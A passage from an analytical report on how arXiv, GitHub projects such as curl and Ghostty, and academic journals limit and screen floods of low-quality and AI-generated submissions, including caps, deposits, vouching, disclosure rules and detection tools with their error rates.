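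arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, restricted a different category. Under a rule set out in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section accepts review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously admitted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's reason: generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

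This rule saves arXiv's moderators from judging papers that are hard to assess quickly, but it shifts the work to volunteer reviewers at journals and conferences, where authors must now send a survey before posting it. Authors without the time or reputation to get through that process lose a quick way to publish their views. Others could avoid the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey and presenting it as original research.

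### Capping each person's submissions

GitHub, individual projects, and some funders and conferences have tried caps per person. In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests a user without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) can have open at once. A user at the limit must close a request or get one merged before opening another. Requests that an AI agent opens for the user count towards the limit, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors without giving them write access. An organisation can also apply a limit to all its projects without configuring each one, as described in GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*. DataFusion, a database query engine, uses a cap of three.

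Caps work well against a few people who submit a lot. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, described enthusiastic users who submitted many pull requests that each needed nearly the same review. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. Both comments are testimonials that GitHub chose for its own feature in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, and neither project gave a before-and-after count.

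Caps look less promising against slop. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 slop requests from 1,074 accounts. If every project had allowed each account only one request ever, at least 1,074 would still have arrived, so the cap could have removed at most 40%. At Click, it could have removed at most 35 of the 291 requests, or 12%.

GitHub's cap is weaker than that, because it limits how many pull requests a person can have open, not how many they can send. Maintainers often close slop within hours, so someone limited to one open request could still send more than three a day. The cap is therefore least effective where maintainers reject bad work quickly. Where reviews take months, it holds back honest contributors, who may have several good changes waiting and can't submit another until someone looks at them.

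A determined sender can also open several accounts, each with its own allowance. Spreading requests across projects is even easier, and GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from opening requests in hundreds of others. The company says it is exploring controls that work across projects. Authors can also spread papers across journals. Suchak and colleagues describe a research group that submitted two papers on body shape index to two journals at the same time, and both were accepted. A limit of one paper per author at each journal would not have stopped either submission.

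GitHub's main argument for caps is that contributors who can have only a few requests open must decide which changes most deserve review before a maintainer spends any time on them. In terms of the signalling theory described earlier, a cap once again makes contributors give something up when they submit, because a place used for a weak change is not available for a better one.

Suppose a contributor has ten changes, two of them good, and each takes an hour and a half to review. Without a cap, the maintainers spend 15 hours to find the two good ones. With a cap of two, a contributor who knows which changes are good sends those, and the maintainers spend three hours. A contributor who can't tell sends two at random, which also take three hours to review but include only 0.4 good changes on average, the same proportion as without a cap.

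The argument holds for contributors who have several changes and can judge them, such as Homebrew's enthusiasts. It does not apply to someone whose agent has produced a single pull request, since that person gives up nothing by sending it. A cap also rarely harms beginners, who usually start with one request. A project loses little by setting a cap if its maintainers answer good contributors reasonably quickly or exempt them.

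### Admitting only known contributors

A site that receives one submission each from hundreds of strangers needs a limit that applies to the first submission. arXiv adopted one on 21 January 2026. Until then, first-time submitters needed only an email address from a university or other reputable institution, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Now an established arXiv author in the same field must endorse them. People who have already posted in that section of arXiv are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, much of it AI-generated.

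Endorsement shifts a little of the screening onto people who know the field, and most established authors will notice it only when a student asks for help. It is hardest on researchers outside universities or in small departments who don't know a suitable author. People need to be endorsed only once, so an endorsed author can go on to submit poor work, and a paper mill needs only one endorsed person to put their name on its papers. arXiv has since added a one-year ban for researchers who submit AI output they haven't checked, but The Next Web points out that this will not catch fluent papers with false or empty claims.

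Total submissions have not obviously fallen. In 2026 arXiv was receiving an average of 24,000 new papers a month, and often more than 30,000. These totals include established authors as well as newcomers, so they can't show whether endorsement reduced submissions from the people it targets.

In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has given a formal role. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, examined the AI policies of 209 open-source projects and described five that restrict outside code even though their own maintainers use AI agents heavily.

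| Project | Who may submit code | What others can still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | People the project invites | Bug reports, analysis, context |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers | Bug reports, testing, technical discussion |
| Swamp | The internal development team | Problems and requirements |
| Symfony Language Tools | Maintainers | Issues that explain a problem |
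| Ghostty, a terminal program | People a maintainer has vouched for | Issues, discussion, requests for a vouch |

These projects refuse code from strangers whether a person or an AI wrote it. Robles and German's explanation is that once a maintainer understands a bug, directing an agent to fix it may now take less time than checking somebody else's fix. The useful part of an outside contribution is then the description of the problem, which the projects still want.

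tldraw, a toolkit for drawing applications, also refuses outside pull requests, as MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports. Flue, a framework for building agents, closes each one automatically and turns it into an issue if it fixes a bug or a discussion if it proposes a feature. The sender's idea survives, but no maintainer has to check the code.

There is some evidence that a project's own agents can replace outside work. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. Vercel then set up a team of agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, the company said the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged. A volunteer with a small project may not have maintainers who can direct agents, or the money to run them.

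Turning off pull requests stops low-quality AI-generated code, but the senders can use any channel that remains open. An AI agent can write a bug report as easily as a fix, and disproving a false report may take longer than rejecting a bad patch. GitHub is developing caps on issues and an option to limit them to collaborators, so it evidently expects projects to need limits on issues too. A project that also closes issues stops hearing from users about real faults.

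An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the software, but Robles and German stress that it has never included a right to have changes reviewed. A contributor whom a project shuts out can still maintain a separate version, although keeping it up to date takes continuing work and few other users may ever find it.

### What closing does to newcomers

A project that refuses all submissions from strangers keeps out slop but immediately loses the good changes they would have sent. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, maintainers still merged about 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests, but fewer than 1% of the requests labelled as slop. Closing therefore makes more sense for a project like Click than for one where outsiders' work is still often useful.

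Over time, a project that limits outside submissions also loses potential long-term contributors. Review teaches newcomers how a project works and lets maintainers see who is careful, responsive and likely to stay. Outsiders can start this process on their own when contribution is open, but under invitation or vouching an insider has to choose them first. Robles and German warn that people tend to favour others like themselves, so insiders may recruit from their own circles. Users whose needs the maintainers don't share also lose influence, because they can no longer write a feature themselves and submit it.

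Limiting submissions from newcomers could make it harder to replace maintainers. Suppose a project has eight maintainers who each stay for four years, so it needs two replacements a year. If one in 200 first-time contributors eventually becomes a maintainer, the project needs 400 of them a year. If it instead accepts only newcomers it has vouched for, and vouches for 50 a year, one in 25 must become a maintainer. This is possible if vouching selects committed people, but a project that accepts no outside code has to find new maintainers some other way.

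Nobody has measured whether closed projects run short of maintainers. The settings are less than a year old, and becoming a maintainer can take much longer. Robles and German base their warning on how projects have recruited in the past and on a handful of current examples. They recommend that projects deliberately train future maintainers rather than reopen to everyone, because reopening would bring back the review work that made closing attractive. Some projects already reserve simple tasks for beginners, and a project with restricted access could offer such tasks to people who have written several useful bug reports.

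Agents may make the problem hard to notice as it develops. A core team of three with good agents can fix more bugs and release more often than before, so the usual signs of health can improve even as fewer people understand the code. A better warning sign is a drop in the number of people outside the core team who could take over a major part of the project if a maintainer left.

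## Asking for commitment and removing the reward for volume

Caps and closed channels limit submissions but don't change people's reasons for sending them. Gatekeepers can instead try to change those reasons by penalizing careless submissions or reducing what senders can gain. Both approaches also deter some good contributors, and reducing the reward may deter them before careless ones.

### Why people send so much

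Many researchers need publications to keep or improve their jobs, because universities and hospitals count papers when they hire and promote. Some have also paid a cash bonus for each paper. In 2020 the Chinese government told institutions to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on counting them. Journals can't make a change like that, because employers decide how to reward publication. Publishers that charge authors on acceptance also earn more when they accept more papers.

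Some contributors to software projects want a bug bounty, a cash reward that some organisations pay for reporting a security flaw. Others want a busy public record to show employers. In a Reddit discussion that Afroz and colleagues analysed, one user blamed a tough job market for an "incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes". GitHub adds a pull request to the contributor's public activity chart as soon as it is opened, even if a maintainer later closes it, so part of this reward doesn't depend on quality.

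Some senders aren't after a reward. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that many people who sent curl worthless security reports seemed to believe they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them. Removing a payment may not stop these people, though requiring more work from them might.

### How a deposit changes the calculation

Suppose a submission has a chance p of acceptance, brings its sender a benefit B if accepted, and costs c to prepare. The gatekeeper also takes a deposit f, which it returns on acceptance and keeps on rejection. The sender's average gain is

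pB − c − (1 − p)f.

Let B be $500, roughly what curl paid for a low-severity flaw according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. A careless sender who spends $1 of effort on a report with a 2% chance of success gains $9 on average, so an agent that sends a hundred would earn about $900. With a $20 deposit, the same sender loses an average of $10.60 per report. A careful sender who does $100 of work and succeeds 40% of the time gains an average of $100 without the deposit and $88 with it.

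A sender breaks even on average when the deposit is (pB − c)/(1 − p), which is about $9 for the careless sender and $167 for the careful one. Any deposit between those amounts deters only the careless sender. A fee that the gatekeeper always keeps would also work, but only between $9 and $100, because careful senders would pay it even when they succeed. The right amount also depends on the reward. At $1,220, curl's average award, a $20 deposit would still leave the careless sender $3.80 ahead on average.

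The calculation treats $20 as the same loss for everyone, but for a student in a poor country it may be several days' food. Some people have no bank card that works abroad. A paper mill can add the deposit to its customer's bill. A deposit therefore works better against individuals who send many low-effort reports than against an organised business, and it can exclude honest people whose work would pass any test of quality.

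Rejected submissions are not always careless. During much of 2026, about 43% of the security reports that curl received described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability, according to Stenberg. Those reporters had helped the project, but they would have lost their money under a rule that keeps the deposit for every rejected report. It would be fairer to keep the deposit only when a submission is worthless. If a careful sender has a 10% chance of that verdict, a $20 deposit costs them $2 on average. But reviewers would then have to settle arguments about which submissions are worthless, and a project that keeps the money has a reason to be harsh. The project could remove that incentive by giving the money to charity.

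Stenberg considered a refundable charge in 2025 but thought it a "rather hostile" step for a project that tries to be open to everyone. In January 2026, he objected that collecting money internationally is complicated, that refunds and disputed payments would create work, and that a charge would keep out some people with legitimate findings. He preferred to stop paying rewards but did not rule out charging later.

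### Submission fees at journals and conferences

Economics and finance journals have charged authors to submit for decades, often between about a hundred dollars and several hundred, and they generally keep the money whatever they decide. Leading economics journals still reject more than nine in ten papers, so the fees evidently don't limit submissions to papers with a good chance of acceptance. Under the model, this is probably because even a 2% chance of acceptance is worth $400 to an author if a paper in a top journal is worth $20,000 over a career. Comparing journals with and without fees reveals little about a fee's effect, because the journals also differ in prestige and in how many authors would want to publish there anyway.

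IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, aimed its fee at people who submit several papers. A paper was free if none of its authors appeared on another submission, and otherwise cost $100. The organisers set the proceeds aside to support reviewers. The fee gave a group with ten papers a reason to drop its weakest, but someone with a single careless paper paid nothing. A student's only paper could still be charged if a supervisor who co-authored it was also on another submission.

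Charging at submission would also change the publisher's incentives. Suppose a journal accepts one submission in five and charges $2,000 per accepted paper. Charging $400 per submission instead would bring in the same money, and the publisher would no longer earn more by accepting a doubtful paper. But rejected authors would help pay for the accepted papers, and the publisher would profit from attracting submissions that had no chance of acceptance.

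### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for many organisations. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, provided the money in later years. By the end the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000, and Stenberg considered it a success for most of that time.

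About one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. In 2025 the rate fell to one in twenty or thirty. Of the reports received that year by July, about 20% were AI slop and only 5% were genuine. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled the senders of many of the others, in ways that were harder to spot.

Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At one genuine flaw in six reports, the team spent 9 to 72 hours for each flaw it found, and at one in twenty it spent 30 to 240. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. HackerOne lowered the reputation score of people who sent invalid reports, but a new user could open another account the following week.

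In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. The project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The evidence for that explanation was mixed from the start. HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that report volumes at those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Money may have been necessary for the flood, but it can't explain why the flood was so much worse at curl than at other projects that also paid.

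The results are harder to interpret because the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the rewards ended. In his newsletter of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though some slop still arrived. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but he wondered whether senders just hadn't found the new address. GitHub lacked tools the team needed, such as labels for marking slop and a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. In his newsletter of 13 March 2026, Stenberg wrote that no reporter had so far questioned the missing money, and that it was too early for firm conclusions.

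Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by late April the slop had stopped being a problem, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16%. Because the number of reports had doubled and the confirmed share had tripled, there were about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost every report showed signs of AI help. In May, more than one report a day was arriving, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them.

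Ending the bounty probably doesn't account for most of this improvement. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are the likelier cause, since those projects did not all change their rewards at the same time. The total number of reports did not fall after curl ended the bounty, but the change may still have discouraged some slop, and more reports might have come if curl had kept paying.

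The deposit model shows why cutting rewards is risky, and why curl may have avoided the worst effects. The careless sender stops when B falls below c/p, which is $50. The careful sender stops when it falls below $250, so a cut large enough to stop careless senders would also stop careful ones. But if AI tools reduce the cost of a careful sender's work from $100 to $10, that sender continues until the reward falls below $25, and a reward between $25 and $50 stops only the careless sender. The table shows the average gain per submission in each case. The last row assumes that without a bounty, public credit for a find is worth $40 to its sender.

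| Rule | Careless sender | Careful sender | Careful sender with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 reward | +$9 | +$100 | +$190 |
| $500 reward and $20 deposit | −$10.60 | +$88 | +$178 |
| Credit only, worth $40 | −$0.20 | −$84 | +$6 |

This fits what happened at curl, although nobody has measured how much its reporters value credit. Stenberg had expected to lose some professional researchers and thought the project might have to accept that. The total number of good reports rose, but skilled researchers who used to spend days on one flaw may have gone elsewhere.

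Since neither rewards nor slop could explain the load any longer, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described almost immediate relief, and no emergency arose. He had feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once when curl reopened, but in his newsletter of 8 August 2026 he counted seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity flaw. That was close to the rate in May, so people had not saved up many reports during the pause.

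The relief was short-lived. From 26 October the project required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders could help assess and fix them. Attackers also see those flaws earlier, so serious ones stay private. The team considered dismissing low-severity flaws, but the international system that assigns vulnerability numbers allows appeals, and someone else could assign the number. Instead, the team raised the standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. Fewer bugs will now earn a number and the credit that goes with it, which may discourage trivial reports, although Stenberg's stated purpose was to save work.

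### Asking for disclosure

Most projects never offered a cash reward they could cut, but they can make demands of contributors. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with rules on AI use by contributors. Of the 118, 51% welcomed AI, 27% permitted it without encouraging it, and 22% discouraged or banned it. In the same group, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a person to take part in the work.

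An honest contributor can disclose AI use in one sentence, which can help a reviewer know what kind of mistake to look for. Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, says it encourages disclosure for that reason and not to police anyone. But disclosure is a weak filter, because giving extra scrutiny only to requests with a disclosure would have missed about 86% of the slop that Raskin and colleagues counted. The extra scrutiny would also fall on people who read the rules, since they are the most likely to disclose.

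Some of the submitters who didn't disclose AI use broke no rule, since many projects don't ask. In May 2025 curl added a box for declaring AI use to its report form, but RedMonk writes that this didn't help. By autumn 2026 every report involved AI to some extent, so the answer would no longer distinguish one report from another. Some projects have stopped caring about disclosure. The ClickHouse database project tells contributors that AI is a normal tool, like a code editor, and that they needn't mention it.

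GitHub could have made some disclosure automatic, but in 2025 it let people draft issues with its Copilot assistant and post them under their own names without marking them as AI-written. Vague disclosure rules don't help either. Hora and Robbes found policies that ask for disclosure when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", and contributors can easily disagree about what those words mean.

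### Asking for an explanation

Other rules require a named person who understands the change. The *Ai Policy* of webpack, a tool for packaging web applications, says that contributors must read any AI-generated code before asking for a review and be able to answer questions about it. The Python tool uv bars autonomous agents for the same reason. Ghostty tells people not to contribute changes they can't explain without AI's help.

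Somebody who already understands the work can explain it quickly. Suppose an explanation takes $5 of a careful contributor's time and $15 of a careless one's, because the careless one first has to find out what the code does. In the example with a $500 reward, the careful sender's gain falls from $100 to $95, and the careless sender's falls from $9 to a loss of $6. Only the careful sender still gains from submitting, and nobody has to handle money. But this no longer works if the careless sender asks an agent to write the explanation.

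For that reason some projects want it in the contributor's own words. Stenberg advises security reporters to begin with a short paragraph they wrote themselves, and sees it as a sign that they haven't understood the flaw if they can't. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, goes much further and requires a detailed human-written description to accompany every line the contributor did not write personally. It also tells people with imperfect English to try their best without AI. For a careful contributor who isn't fluent, following such a rule could take more work than making the change, and maintainers still have to guess who wrote the words.

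A demand may be worth making even if it deters nobody. Stenberg also asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported flaw. Writing one used to be difficult and now takes "just a prompt or two", so it no longer proves much about the sender's effort. But it shows the team whether the problem is real, and developers can turn it into an automated test for the fix. Asking a question on a pull request is also useful, because people who send work and never return won't answer. Maintainers closed or flagged 20 of the slop requests because the senders did not answer. Asking takes a reviewer's time unless the question is the same for everyone and a program can ask it.

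### Sponsorship by an existing member

In August 2025, Ghostty began requiring contributors to declare any AI assistance. By late January 2026, it had restricted AI-generated code to maintainers and to issues the project had already accepted, and threatened to permanently ban people who submitted bad AI-generated work. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, called the policy an "anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one. Posting on GitHub as mitchellh (2026), he promised to keep helping junior developers who put AI aside and did their best.

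A fortnight later he released Vouch, a system that lets existing members approve or block outsiders, as Willison (2026) described. Ghostty's contributor guide sets out the steps for a newcomer:

1. Open a discussion that briefly explains what you want to change and why, in your own words and without AI.
2. Wait for a maintainer to approve you by posting a short command.
3. Submit pull requests as usual. Software automatically closes any from people who have no approval.

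Maintainers therefore read a paragraph before they read any code. If that takes two minutes, checking 45 newcomers takes an hour and a half, compared with 7.5 hours for the ten-minute first looks in the earlier example. Newcomers whose ideas don't suit the project also find out before writing the code.

Unlike a new account, approval gives a contributor something to lose. A vouched contributor who sends rubbish loses a status that took some effort to get, so the threat works somewhat like a deposit that requires no money. However, the person who vouches risks nothing under Ghostty's published steps. A project could make people vouch more carefully by withdrawing the right from anyone who repeatedly approves contributors it later has to block. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that projects can also reuse one another's lists.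 This would save a trusted contributor from starting again at each project.

Approving a task before accepting code for it can fail when the task is based on a false report, as tldraw found. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, used AI scripts to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which described problems the AI had invented. Outsiders' agents then wrote pull requests to fix those problems. Since most slop pull requests link to an issue, a link is weak evidence of care unless a maintainer has checked the issue.

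### Banning AI-written work

Some projects refuse AI-generated contributions entirely. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, treats such code as "tainted" and requires written permission from its core team before anyone adds it. Copyright matters there because NetBSD's permissive licence is incompatible with code copied from projects under stricter licences.

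A ban gives maintainers a short reason to close a request without arguing about its quality. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers cited a breach of AI policy for 141 of the slop requests, more often than any other stated reason. But RedMonk considers enforcement largely symbolic, because AI-written code increasingly looks like human-written code. Maintainers cited only an AI-like appearance for another 117 of the slop requests, and people who wrote their own code have no easy way to prove it.

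The two projects with the most slop requests have very different rules. Click closed at least one request because the project allows no generative AI. Transformers welcomes AI-assisted work from people who coordinate it with the maintainers, but has refused it as a first contribution. The comparison can't show that bans fail, because either project may have adopted its rules after much of the slop had arrived. But it suggests that people who never read a project's rules will keep submitting whatever those rules say, so the rules work only if maintainers or software enforce them. Afroz and colleagues found, from interviews and a survey, that communities tend to choose the defences that take the least effort.

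### Declarations and identifiers at journals

Journals have made similar demands for years, commonly asking authors to declare that a manuscript is original and that no other journal is considering it, and to state what each author did and whether they used AI. A paper mill that sends one manuscript to several journals makes a false declaration each time, with almost no effort. The declaration is useful later if the journal finds evidence of a breach, because the journal can then reject or retract the paper without proving that the data are fake.

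Many journals also ask for an ORCID identifier, a permanent number that stays with a researcher through changes of name or employer. Anyone with an email address can register for one free, so the number alone proves little. Entries that a university or publisher has added directly to the person's record are better evidence, and ORCID shows who supplied each entry. A record with ten years of such entries takes much longer to replace than a new account. Identity checks catch invented authors, reviewers and editors, but they can't establish who did the work, so a real doctor with a real employer can buy a paper and still pass them.

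## Screening submissions before a person reads them

Identity checks can't establish whether a paper's contents are genuine, so publishers also run software on the manuscript. One large publisher told STM that a new tool had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Software projects were running automated tests on incoming code long before AI agents arrived. Both kinds of check take almost no reviewer time per submission, but a person has to deal with the software's mistakes.

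### What journal tools look for

Wiley's detection service, which produced the earlier figure of one submission in seven, checks for six things, according to Retraction Watch's *Up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of Wiley journals flagged*: text similar to known paper-mill papers, odd phrases, irregular publishing patterns among the authors, false identities, signs of generative AI, and manuscripts that don't fit the journal's subject. In a pilot at more than 270 journals, which received 10,000 manuscripts a month, the service flagged 10% to 13%. The journals rejected 600 to 1,000 a month before peer review. If every rejection followed a flag, editors acted on at least 46% of the flags. They may have rejected some papers for being weak, so the figures don't establish how many were fake.

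The odd phrases come from mills that copy published text and try to hide the plagiarism with a paraphrasing program, which swaps words for synonyms even inside fixed technical terms. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) gives the examples "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure. Cabanac's screener searches published papers for thousands of these "tortured phrases". To catch variants, it can look for the words of a phrase anywhere within a five-word window, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It doesn't accept uploaded manuscripts, but several publishers, including Wiley and Springer Nature, use its phrase list in their own checks.

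One tortured phrase could be an accident, so the screener counts them. CNRS News reports that at least 98% of the 2021 papers containing two or more were found to be plagiarised when reassessed. But even a search for fixed phrases makes mistakes. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote a separate program that publishers can run themselves and compared it with the original screener in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. In 100 of the 200 results they examined, both programs had found the same listed phrases. Another 48 were false alarms, mostly because of how the underlying database indexed special characters and figures. The other 52 were misses, because the phrase list had gaps or the new program skipped tables, figures and references. A paper that quotes tortured phrases only to discuss them will also be flagged until a person checks it, as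 *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) notes about itself.

Image tools look for pictures that an author has altered or reused. Imagetwin, one of the main products, compares a manuscript's figures with more than 150 million academic images. In a pilot at several Wiley journals, it found more than three times as many image problems as human reviewers did alone, according to Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange*. Software has a clear advantage here because reviewers are unlikely to remember a picture from an unrelated journal. But Elisabeth Bik warned in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* that such tools may wrongly flag low-contrast images from older papers.

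Other programs check the reference list. Cabanac's screener has found more than 764,000 articles that cite at least one retracted paper, but only about 5,000 that cite five or more. An honest author can easily cite a paper before it is retracted or without knowing about the retraction, so one such reference means little. A long list of references unrelated to the subject is more suspicious, such as the 139 citations of one academic in the special issue that Wise examined.

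Author data can also expose a paper mill. Publishers check email addresses and ORCID records, and look for signs of coordination between submissions. They repeat some checks at revision and again before acceptance because a mill may, for example, add paying customers to the author list late. According to HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale*, Taylor & Francis audited 452 manuscripts with requests to add at least three authors after submission, and refused 81% of the requests. Manuscripts with refused requests were also more likely to contain tortured phrases and undeclared conflicts of interest.

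Screening can spare reviewers a lot of work. PLOS combined checks for duplicates, plagiarism and altered images with closer scrutiny of study types that are often mass-produced. Its desk rejection rate rose from 13% to 40% between 2021 and 2025. Some of the additional rejections were genuine but poor papers, and the flood probably lowered the average quality of submissions.

### A test on 2.6 million cancer papers

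Publishers rarely reveal how accurate their tools are. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the *BMJ* in January 2026, is the fullest public test. To see whether a program could recognise the templates that mills reuse, the researchers adapted BERT, a language model suited to sorting text into categories. They trained it on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database had tagged as paper-mill work, using only titles and abstracts because full texts are often behind paywalls. The model scores each sentence and flags a paper if the average score passes a threshold, which the researchers set to keep false positives rare.

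The researchers also needed 2,202 genuine papers for comparison, though nobody can be sure that a paper is genuine. They chose papers from four leading journals, from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and from among Taiwan's most cited cancer research. They included 101 papers from Chinese institutions to make the model less likely to mistake Chinese authors' style of English for fraud.

They then measured sensitivity, the share of bad papers that a tool flags, and specificity, the share of good papers that it does not flag.

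| Test papers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training collection | 87% (239 of 276) | 96% (263 of 275) |
| Suspect papers listed by image experts, with new genuine papers | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) | 99% (3,073 of 3,100) |

The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had criticised for using the wrong genetic sequences or cell lines. It had no information about those errors, so its flags are somewhat related to bad science as well as wording.

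The researchers next applied the model to 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It was 36% for papers whose first author worked in China, 20% for Iran and 2% for the United States. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10% in 2022.

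Some of the 261,245 flagged papers are genuine. The researchers estimated that if mills had produced 10% of cancer papers, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. The correction for imperfect tools described earlier gives very different results depending on specificity. Given that 9.87% of the cancer papers were flagged, about 6.7% are fake and roughly 108,000 flags are wrong with the first row's figures, while 10.4% are fake and about 21,000 flags are wrong with the second row's. Both calculations assume that ordinary cancer papers resemble the chosen genuine ones, which came largely from elite journals and a few countries.

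The researchers argued that the model does not unfairly target Chinese authors, since papers from China made up 90% of the fakes it missed but only 47% of all the test papers. This is weak evidence of how often the model flags honest researchers in China. About half the test papers were fakes from paper mills, and few of the genuine ones are likely to have come from China, so most of the Chinese papers must have been fakes. If the model missed fakes from every country equally often, about 90% of its misses would be Chinese anyway. The researchers accept that some risk of bias remains.

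### What a flag is worth

The tool in the earlier example had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If it screens 1,000 submissions, the number of bad ones determines how far an editor can trust a flag.

| Share that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Bad ones missed | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 414 | 27 | 46 | 94% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 10 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
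| 1% | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |

The tool is equally accurate in every row, but when bad submissions are rare, the small fraction of good ones it flags by mistake outnumbers the bad ones it catches. The shares of 46% and 2% are the highest and lowest that COPE and STM found at different journals, so two editors using the same tool may need to treat its flags quite differently.

A journal in the last row that rejected every flagged paper would turn away 50 honest authors to stop nine fakes. If an editor instead spends 20 minutes checking each flagged paper, the work takes about 20 hours, and the other 941 papers move on without this check, with only one fake among them. The *BMJ* model's users work this way. Three journals have built it into their submission systems, and their editors never reject a paper solely because the model flagged it.

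A flag is much stronger when a second sign of trouble with a different cause supports it. In the last row, a second tool with the same accuracy would confirm the flags on about eight of the nine fakes and only two or three of the 50 good papers, if the two tools make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that both judge writing style are likely to flag the same honest people, so a suspicious style together with a reused image is better evidence.

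Acting on any single flag from a long list of checks would affect many good papers. If a publisher ran 25 unrelated checks and each wrongly flagged 1% of good papers, about 22% of good papers would get at least one flag. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested 23 detectors of AI-written text. Each wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. The total would have been higher if the detectors had not often flagged the same abstracts.

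### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Early research found that several popular AI-text detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language, whose wording tends to be more predictable. The detection company Turnitin replied that its tool showed a significant difference only for texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many abstracts and most pull request descriptions are shorter than that. The same paper raises the concern that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

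Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing company, each with the version its human editors had corrected. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common. One detector wrongly flagged none of the originals and another flagged all of them. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so an author who pays for help with English can't know whether it will make a wrong flag more or less likely.

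Detectors may also flag authors who use AI only to correct their English. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that two leading commercial detectors labelled a noticeable share of human-written reviews as AI-generated after an AI had polished them. A journal that allows polishing but forbids AI authorship can't reliably enforce the distinction with these tools.

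*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that one threshold can also give very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text, and recommends never basing a decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. A gatekeeper can measure the rate for its own authors by running a tool on submissions from before 2022, and can compare the rates for different countries. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes such a check on essays that predate ChatGPT. Two commercial detectors had very low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only clear "AI" verdicts, but much higher rates when they also counted "mixed" verdicts.

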